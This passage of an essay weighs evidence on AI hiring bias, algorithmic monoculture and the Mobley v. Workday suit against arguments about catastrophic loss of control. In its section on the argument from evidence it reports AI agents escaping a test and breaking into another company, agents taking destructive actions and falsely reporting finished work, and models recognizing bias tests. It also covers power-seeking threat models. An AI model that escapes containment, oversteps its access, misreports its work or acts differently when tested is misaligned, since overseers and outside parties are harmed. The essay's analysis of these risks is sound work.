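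Separate models don't guarantee separate judgments either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Chance would give 33 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulation using real résumés, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas purely random choices would have left out about 0.3 percent. (Some of that gap is legitimate, because competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants were poor matches.)

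Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate the two kinds of agreement. They tested ten open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. In each trial, a model chose between two job applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6 to 17.3 percent.

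Most of the added agreement came from the models giving more weight to skills, degrees and previous job titles. But post-training also lowered the callback rate for older applicants by about 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. (Raghavan helped start the debate with a 2021 paper on shared hiring algorithms.) They point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work however many algorithms employers use. When one firm hires the shared model's top-ranked candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up. In the five-employer example, the 400 people everyone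 rejects would leave more openings for the other 600. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must raise unemployment, but it is less reassuring about who stays unemployed. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges may have better luck with the next, whereas a shared model that misjudges her is likely to repeat the error in every job search until somebody changes the model. Hedden and Raghavan agree that monoculture can change who is excluded, but they doubt that it is more likely to single out a particular race or gender. That depends on whether the models share a bias, and the results on age suggest that they sometimes do.

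### What audits of hiring and lending find

Researchers usually test hiring for bias by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with 14 language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, a gap about as large as the one researchers had found among large American employers. No model released since 2024 significantly favored White names. Most of them favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favored women, in one case by 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

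Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and made 40,726 requests, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference by group. In yes-or-no decisions, the overall gap was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. But hiring was the only field where they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, so they could have missed a small penalty in lending or triage.

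Results may differ for pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated a salary for every version, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent on average. On a salary of $80,000, that is about $780 to $2,260 a year.

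Part of this gap came from wording, as the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used the same adjectives for both, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The five models also included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Even so, a model that treats men and women alike when choosing whom to interview might still suggest different pay for them.

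### Are newer models less biased?

Newer models seem less biased against Black applicants and women on overt measures, where the model is given a name or some other plain sign of the applicant's group. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, which may have overcorrected at first. Their evidence fits that explanation, but they did not test it directly. But post-training made most of the models in Bone and colleagues' study harsher toward older applicants.

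A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models offered that explanation only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no detectable racial difference. Good behavior during obvious tests therefore can't fully explain the improvement. However, Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context, and models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

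Covert measures test for bias that appears in a model's responses to indirect signals such as dialect, or in the associations it makes between words. The evidence from these measures is older and less encouraging. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and that instructions to be fair could hide bias without removing it. In 2025, Bai and colleagues found that models that passed explicit tests of bias still showed stereotypes when they compared two candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also found strong stereotyped associations in how the models it tested represent words.

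Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their result may not extend to dialect, photographs or explicit statements about race. The newest models may also have improved on measures of covert bias, but tests that use only names can't show whether they have.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring in the United States has not yet established whether the software discriminated. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to other companies. He and other applicants say its tools screened them out because of race, sex, age or disability. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions.

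Much of the case concerns disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. This suits claims about algorithms because plaintiffs can rarely show that a model's maker meant to exclude anyone. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on the theory. According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held.

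Judge Rita Lin has mostly ruled for the applicants so far. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

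More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday says most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

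If Workday is right, its customers are further from a monoculture than the lawsuit implies. The company also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to infer a shared algorithm from a string of rejections. But applicants can seldom see whether software scored them, and the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze the effect on older people because the data the parties obtained contain no ages. Widespread bias could therefore be hard to prove even if it existed.

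Racial disparities in the pymetrics data were larger for some positions than the overall figures suggest. US regulators generally investigate when a group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true extent of the disparities is uncertain.

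### What better models change

Greater capability makes surveillance worse overall. A better model makes fewer mistakes about people, which matters a great deal to anyone it might otherwise have wrongly accused. But it also makes watching everyone cheaper and more useful, and being watched is a harm even when the record is accurate. Law could prevent much of this, for example by requiring a warrant for purchased data. Without such limits, as analysis gets cheaper, people lose some of the protection they had when they were too much trouble to investigate.

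Newer models have mostly reduced the overt race and gender gaps in each hiring decision, but they have also led employers to use AI for more decisions. If a tool has a bias of two percentage points, the disfavored group loses the equivalent of 20,000 callbacks for every million applications its members submit. With a bias of 0.2 points, the group loses the same number over ten million applications. Such a tool may still be an improvement if it replaces more biased recruiters. There is less reason for optimism about age discrimination, and too little evidence to judge discrimination based on dialect and other covert signals.

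Monoculture probably gets worse as models improve, because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. Fewer people may be misjudged, but those who are will find it harder to escape the error by applying elsewhere. Simple software can also cause this harm, since the pymetrics models scored games and did not need to understand written applications.

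## Arguments for ranking present harms first that do not rest on weak AI

Capable AI can reduce junior hiring, make surveillance cheap and lead dozens of employers to reject the same applicant. Establishing these harms is not enough to rank them ahead of loss of control. A critic must also address loss of control, or explain why nobody should weigh the two against each other.

Critics who don't rely on AI being weak have at least five arguments for ranking present harms first, which appeal to evidence, rights, legitimacy, common causes and institutions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, uses versions of most of them in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that highly capable models already need urgent governance. They approve of AI companies testing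 whether models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, but they disagree with the way many people who worry about extinction rank risks.

### Ranking by expected harm

The method is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, and to favor whatever reduces the total most. Loi and colleagues think that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by "virtually infinite future generations" always gives a larger total than any harm confined to the present. They conclude that people who rank risks this way can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up the method.

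The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the best option is usually among those with the best effects on the very distant future. Their abstract, which *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* quotes, says that "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects". Anyone who accepts that will spend little on reducing bias in hiring software. But this conclusion depends on the size of the future population, and a person can leave future generations out and still weigh a harm by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would affect.

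Suppose a funder counts only people alive today and has two possible uses for the same sum of money. It could remove 1 percent of a present harm of 1 million units. Or it could cut a 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths by one part in 10,000. With these invented numbers, the gains are:

Present harm: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

Catastrophe: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 8,000

The present harm ranks first only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.25 percent. At 5 percent, for example, the gain from addressing the catastrophe is 40,000, compared with 10,000 for the present harm, so the catastrophe ranks first. AlgorithmWatch is therefore wrong that this kind of ranking needs vast future populations and that it always puts extinction risk first.

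The example assumes that one death counts as one unit, so the present harm is as bad as a million deaths. Few harms in hiring or policing kill anyone. If a wrongful arrest is a tenth as bad as a death, 10 million wrongful arrests equal the million units. But someone who gives double weight to harms that fall on the worst off might put the first gain at 20,000. Loi and colleagues are right that such choices are moral and that the arithmetic can hide them.

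Effective altruists, who try to work out where a given effort does the most good, usually make this comparison using three criteria. Importance is the size of the problem. Tractability is how much of it people would solve by increasing their effort by, say, a tenth. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, which matters because an extra million dollars is a large increase for a small field and the first few projects often achieve the most. In the example, the catastrophe is 80 times as important, because a 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths is 80 million deaths on average. But the share of the present harm that the money removes is 100 times as large as the share of the catastrophic risk it removes, so the present harm ranks slightly higher.

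Figures for neglectedness are incomplete. Loi and colleagues object that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This is a reason to spend the next dollar on present harms if that work receives less, but Loi and colleagues give no total for it. The $336 million is also about a thirtieth of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter.

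Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar calculation using the methods American agencies use for road safety. They consider a $400 billion program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and estimate that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points or more. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years, and get $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the program's cost.

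The weak point is the estimate that the program would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which mostly restates the estimate. Most of the money would also go toward preventing pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI. By their figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself, counting only the benefits to living Americans, if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 50,000. Even if AI safety passes this cost-benefit test, work on discrimination might pass by a wider margin and so be a better use of the money.

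Granting that AI is capable can change the probability in these calculations. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the risk up to 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or research: 65 percent.
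2. They will have strong incentives to do so: 80 percent.
3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes will be much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
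6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. A critic who treats the first claim as certain and keeps the other estimates gets about 8 percent. The same adjustment to the invented example would raise the chance from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent and the gain from 8,000 to about 12,300, enough to rank the catastrophe first.

Such figures are very uncertain. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the six claims gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure above 10 percent. The catastrophe he describes is also humanity's loss of power, which need not kill everyone. And capable AI makes some present harms larger. If the present harm in the example also grew by half, the gain from reducing it would be 15,000 and it would come first again. Accepting that AI is capable therefore doesn't settle the ranking,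 but a critic who ranks by expected harm has to redo the calculation.

### The argument from evidence

Many critics would rather not rank by expected harm at all when one of the probabilities is a guess. Their argument runs:

1. Researchers have documented harms that AI does now, and have proposed remedies.
2. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of losing control of AI.
3. Governments and funders should put harms they can measure ahead of harms they can only guess at.
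4. So present harms come first.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made roughly this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They pointed out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet societies spend little on preventing it because more pressing problems need the money. They compared prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. Part of their case rested on the limits of AI, namely its dependence on people for power and chips, but the appeal to evidence does not require that part.

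The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest defense of the second premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones happen. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events. In the invented example, the experts' figure gives a gain of 24,000 and the superforecasters' about 3,000, so the choice of panel determines which problem ranks first.

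A good track record can't show which forecasters to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to detect this flaw with a standard scoring rule.

Loi and colleagues add that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies, as in coin tosses, and that polls of experts are no substitute. Their warning about polls is reasonable, but their account of the theory is doubtful, because Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how to build the theory on a person's own degrees of belief.

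The problem is the third premise, because an unreliable estimate of a risk isn't necessarily a low one. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were small, and that needs a justification too. A reader made this point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that with billions of lives at stake, even a reliable estimate of 1 percent would justify drastic measures. They recommend policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible, which falls short of ranking present harms first.

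Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For most harms, waiting means some people get hurt before the rules improve, but conclusive evidence of a permanent loss of control might not arrive until it happens.

The second premise has also become weaker. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got out of a closed test in July and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently looking for material to help them complete the test. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports another escape in September. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records destructive actions and false reports of finished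 work in a laboratory trial of agents with email accounts and control of their own computers. None of these failures was permanent, OpenAI could still stop its training runs, and the incidents don't establish a probability of extinction. But they are documented harms of the kind the argument requires, and more capable agents will probably cause more of them.

Richards and colleagues expected warning signs to show when the risk deserved a higher priority, so their ranking was provisional from the start.

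### The argument from rights

Loi and colleagues' main moral objection is that expected-value ranking has no place for rights. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase, rights can work as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good it would bring about elsewhere. Put in premises:

1. Some uses of AI violate basic rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.
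2. No sum of benefits to other people can outweigh such a violation.
3. The case for putting extinction first is a sum of benefits, mostly to people who may never exist.
4. So stopping the violations comes first.

Some philosophers' arguments lend support to ranking present harms first. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with views on which many small claims cannot add up to outweigh one large one, such as the view that no number of cured headaches is worth a life. Mogensen, in *Staking our future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make ordinary moral constraints insignificant. He also raises the non-identity problem. What people do now affects who will be born, so it is hard to say that a choice wronged a future person who would not otherwise have existed.

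Greaves and MacAskill's principle is more modest than its critics suggest. It holds that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, personal sacrifices are comparatively small and "there are no serious side-constraints", as quoted in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that moderate deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have good results, lets the most serious constraints give way if enough is at stake. Only someone who thinks rights are absolute can therefore ignore the probability of catastrophe, because on the moderate view a high enough probability will override the constraint.

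The third premise fails if the calculation counts only living people, since they all have a right not to be killed. But a critic can drop that premise and still object to adding up small claims. In the invented example, the money lowers each living person's chance of death by one in a million. Anyone who misses out on that has only a small complaint, far smaller than that of a man whom the police wrongly jail. The critic can therefore put him first, even though the money would save 8,000 lives on average.

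This is a better argument than the one about possible people, but it leads to conclusions few critics would accept. By the same reasoning, a government should not fund a vaccine that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million if the money could instead spare one person a wrongful arrest. And if the catastrophe did happen, each victim's complaint would be as strong as the prisoner's.

Side-constraints are also unsuited to setting priorities among good causes. They forbid a police force to use a program that picks out innocent people because of their race, whether the chance of extinction is zero or 20 percent. But they don't determine whether a foundation should fund audits of such programs or research on keeping AI under control, since neither choice violates anyone's rights. Governments arguably have a wider duty to protect people from abuses by others, and fulfilling it costs money.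 But if that duty includes protecting people from discrimination by companies, it surely includes protecting them from being killed by companies as well.

### The argument from legitimacy

Another objection concerns who does the ranking. A critic might reason as follows:

1. Deciding which risks come first involves values as well as facts.
2. The people who live with the consequences should decide, through democratic institutions.
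3. A small group with money and forecasts now has far too much influence.
4. If the people affected decided, they would put present harms first.
5. So present harms should come first.

Loi and colleagues argue for the first three. Their example is a fellowship program through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but Loi and colleagues don't identify anything the adviser changed.

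Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this principle to laws that would stop companies from releasing open-weight models. It is a serious objection to burdensome restrictions, but it has much less force against research grants, which limit nobody's freedom except through the taxes that fund them.

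The fourth premise turns the argument into a ranking, and it is a prediction about public opinion. A loss of control over AI would affect everyone alive, so everyone has a claim to take part in the decision, including people who fear extinction more than discrimination. A democratic process could rank either present harms or extinction risk first. It might also exclude many of the people AI already harms, such as data workers in countries whose governments have no say over American AI labs.

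Shulman and Thornley accept that policy needs democratic support, but still want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophe. They argue that voters would throw out a government that followed strong longtermism, because it would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care for minute reductions in risk. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis should be acceptable to voters, since it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. But American agencies mostly infer that willingness from the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs, which is very different from asking them about AI.

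A higher probability of loss of control doesn't weaken the legitimacy argument, because even if voters have more reason to worry, no one else gains the right to decide for them.

### The argument from a common cause

Some critics deny that one has to choose, because they think the same thing produces both dangers:

1. Companies and governments can use AI carelessly when they don't answer to the people it affects.
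2. This lack of accountability causes present harms, and it would also lead to a loss of control, as rivals raced ahead and skimped on testing.
3. Removing a shared cause does more good than treating one of its effects.
4. So holding the powerful to account for what AI does now comes first.

The AI Now Institute provides much of the material for this argument by tracing AI's harms to the power of a few companies, although it treats the most dramatic future dangers as largely a myth. Richards and colleagues state the conclusion more directly, saying that focusing on present concerns can also help prevent extinction. People on the other side accept much of the second premise. Shulman and Thornley, for example, write that competing companies and nations may cut corners in a race to build very capable AI.

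But racing is only one of the causes they describe. Another is that developers have trouble giving an AI system the goal they intend. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program kept heading right instead of going to it. The program had learned to play well but had picked up the wrong goal, and neither greed nor haste was the cause. A laboratory that answered to the public could make the same mistake with a far more powerful system. It might spend longer checking, which would help, but it would still need to know what to check for.

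Reducing the power of the leading companies could make some accidents more likely. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger of a new system and releasing it. With five companies that judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, because the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. Five companies under strict public oversight might all do better than one without it, so the argument counts against dispersing power more than against accountability.

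The particular kinds of accountability that present-harm critics have worked on also differ from accountability in general. A court order requiring a hiring company to record applicants' ages, for example, would help people prove discrimination but would not show whether a laboratory could contain its next model. The argument is most convincing for measures that address both problems, such as protection for employees who report dangerous or illegal conduct. A higher probability of loss of control doesn't weaken the claim that the two dangers share a cause, but it does make neglecting the technical causes more dangerous.

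### The argument from institutions

Loi and colleagues' most original argument is that present harms could lead to catastrophe by a slower route. They describe a chain in which violations of human rights erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that can't coordinate are unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. In premises:

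1. AI is already violating rights on a scale that weakens democracy.
2. Weakened democracies will be unable to handle later threats.
3. Preventing the violations therefore protects people both now and later.
4. Work that does both should come ahead of work aimed only at the later threats.

Carlsmith's estimate gives some indirect support. He is pessimistic about international coordination, and several of his probabilities depend on how well people respond to early accidents. If better institutions reduced his fourth figure from 65 to 50 percent and his fifth from 40 to 30, the overall risk would fall from about 5 percent to 3, a much larger reduction than one part in 10,000. Good institutions would also help against pandemics and nuclear war, so the effort would not be wasted even if fears about AI proved mistaken.

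Those reductions are invented, and Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs more empirical research. Their argument also has the same weakness as the forecasts they criticize. If each of its three links held half the time, all three would hold one time in eight, and they offer no evidence for a better figure. The second premise is also too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union was a dictatorship.

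Some critics may not like how present harms rank under this argument. Using AI to watch journalists or opposition parties damages democracy directly, whereas a model that suggests slightly lower salaries for women does it little or no damage. A critic who thinks the salary gap is urgent because it harms the women affected will need a different argument.

This argument also gives present harms priority partly because they affect humanity's chances later. The ranking then depends partly on the size of the later threats, which is close to the longtermist reasoning that AlgorithmWatch set out to replace. The argument depends on timing as well, because repairing a democracy can take decades. A critic who grants that AI may become dangerously capable within a few years has to ask whether the repairs would come soon enough to help.

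## Evidence on distraction and on how experts rank the risks

Many critics add a claim about cause and effect to their other arguments for priority. They say that talk of catastrophe makes present harms worse by drawing attention away from them. In premises, this distraction argument runs:

1. The public, legislators, journalists and funders have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
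3. Harms that get less attention go untreated for longer.
4. So talk of catastrophe leaves present harms untreated.

The second premise is harder to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 90 of them about present harms. The number of stories about present harms has grown by half, although their share has fallen from 60 to 30 percent. If newspapers would have run 120 such stories without the talk of catastrophe, then it reduced coverage of present harms by 30 stories, but if they would have run only 70, it added 20.

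Even a sound distraction argument supports only the balance version of the priority conclusion, that present harms should get more attention than they do. A city that moves its inspectors from restaurants to a leaking dam will miss some dirty kitchens, but it may still have made the right choice. To support the ranking version, a critic has to show separately that present harms are more urgent than the risks drawing attention away from them.

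### A reconstruction from the press

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put together a more detailed version of the distraction argument from press interviews, a blog post and an editorial in *Nature*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from the harm AI does today.

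Swoboda and colleagues doubt almost all of this. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Attention isn't always zero-sum, since worry about one danger of AI can make people take others more seriously. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

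Their point about ChatGPT is persuasive, but some of their other evidence is weak. They cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, and infer that the company was suppressing talk of all harms rather than using future risks as a distraction, but a company could easily do both. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter and so has an interest in the answer.

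### An experiment on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate effects on society such as bias, or stressed AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much people worried about each kind of risk.

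The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they read. Samples of this size could miss a small effect but would probably reveal a large one. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, for instance, researchers would usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

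This is strong evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination. But a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, whereas a legislative committee with time for ten hearings must drop one subject to take up another. Funders have fixed budgets, and newspapers have limited front-page space. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of exposure to a public debate. The experiments therefore can't show whether talk of catastrophe changes which bills legislators debate, which grants funders make or which stories editors assign.

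### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. These examples show that politicians could act on present harms while people around them were talking about extinction. They don't show that the talk took no time away from present harms, because legislators also spent time on SB 1047 and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used it.

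Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald for evidence on funding and public interest. He found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organizations working on AI ethics were still getting money. This rules out a collapse in interest or funding, but both may have grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. Searches also show what readers look for, which may differ from what editors print. The evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't cover the alarm in 2026 over loss of control.

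Some cases support the other side. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits focus on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. Removing bias and privacy from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* clearly displaced them, even if other bodies cover those subjects.

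Present harms can also lose priority for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact theory, which made algorithmic discrimination harder to challenge. He was acting on a long-standing conservative objection to the theory, not on fear of runaway AI. So critics who find that an agency has neglected discrimination still have to show that talk of catastrophe was the reason. On present evidence, the general claim that such talk distracts from present harms is unproven, but it is plausible in particular institutions, which gives the balance version some support there.

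### What 272 specialists think

How to divide limited attention depends partly on how serious each risk is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to rate the risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Only 4 percent of those who named an employer worked at a frontier AI company, so the results don't simply reflect the industry's view.

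The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for nine of the risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
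|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | above 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | above 10% | 12% |
| Unfair discrimination | above 5% | above 5% |

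The only figure the paper's text gives for discrimination is the minimum that applies to all 24 risks. Neither discrimination nor AI pursuing its own goals was among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with safeguards.

### What counts as a catastrophe

These figures are alarming partly because the study defines catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told the experts to rate each outcome by whichever type of harm reached the highest level. A software failure that cost banks $150 billion and injured nobody would therefore fall in the same category as human extinction.

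The money threshold is low enough to matter. One expert wrote that even with safeguards it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. That would total $100 billion over five years, but it is unclear whether the experts added up losses this way.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments using a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The 21.5 percent figure is not the chance that AI wipes out humanity, or even the chance that it kills a million people.

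The category of dangerous capabilities also combines different kinds of risk. It covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. One expert counted casualties from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine here, although soldiers were using those drones as intended. The better figure for misalignment is the 17 percent for AI pursuing its own goals. But even that figure covers more than loss of control, because the definition includes any AI that acts against ethical standards or its users' goals. One expert expected many narrow systems, built to maximize profit or user engagement, to do economic and social damage without any of them taking over.

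The categories also overlap. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, since a single disaster could fall under several categories. Combining 18 risks at 10 percent each that way would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

### What the ratings can and can't rank

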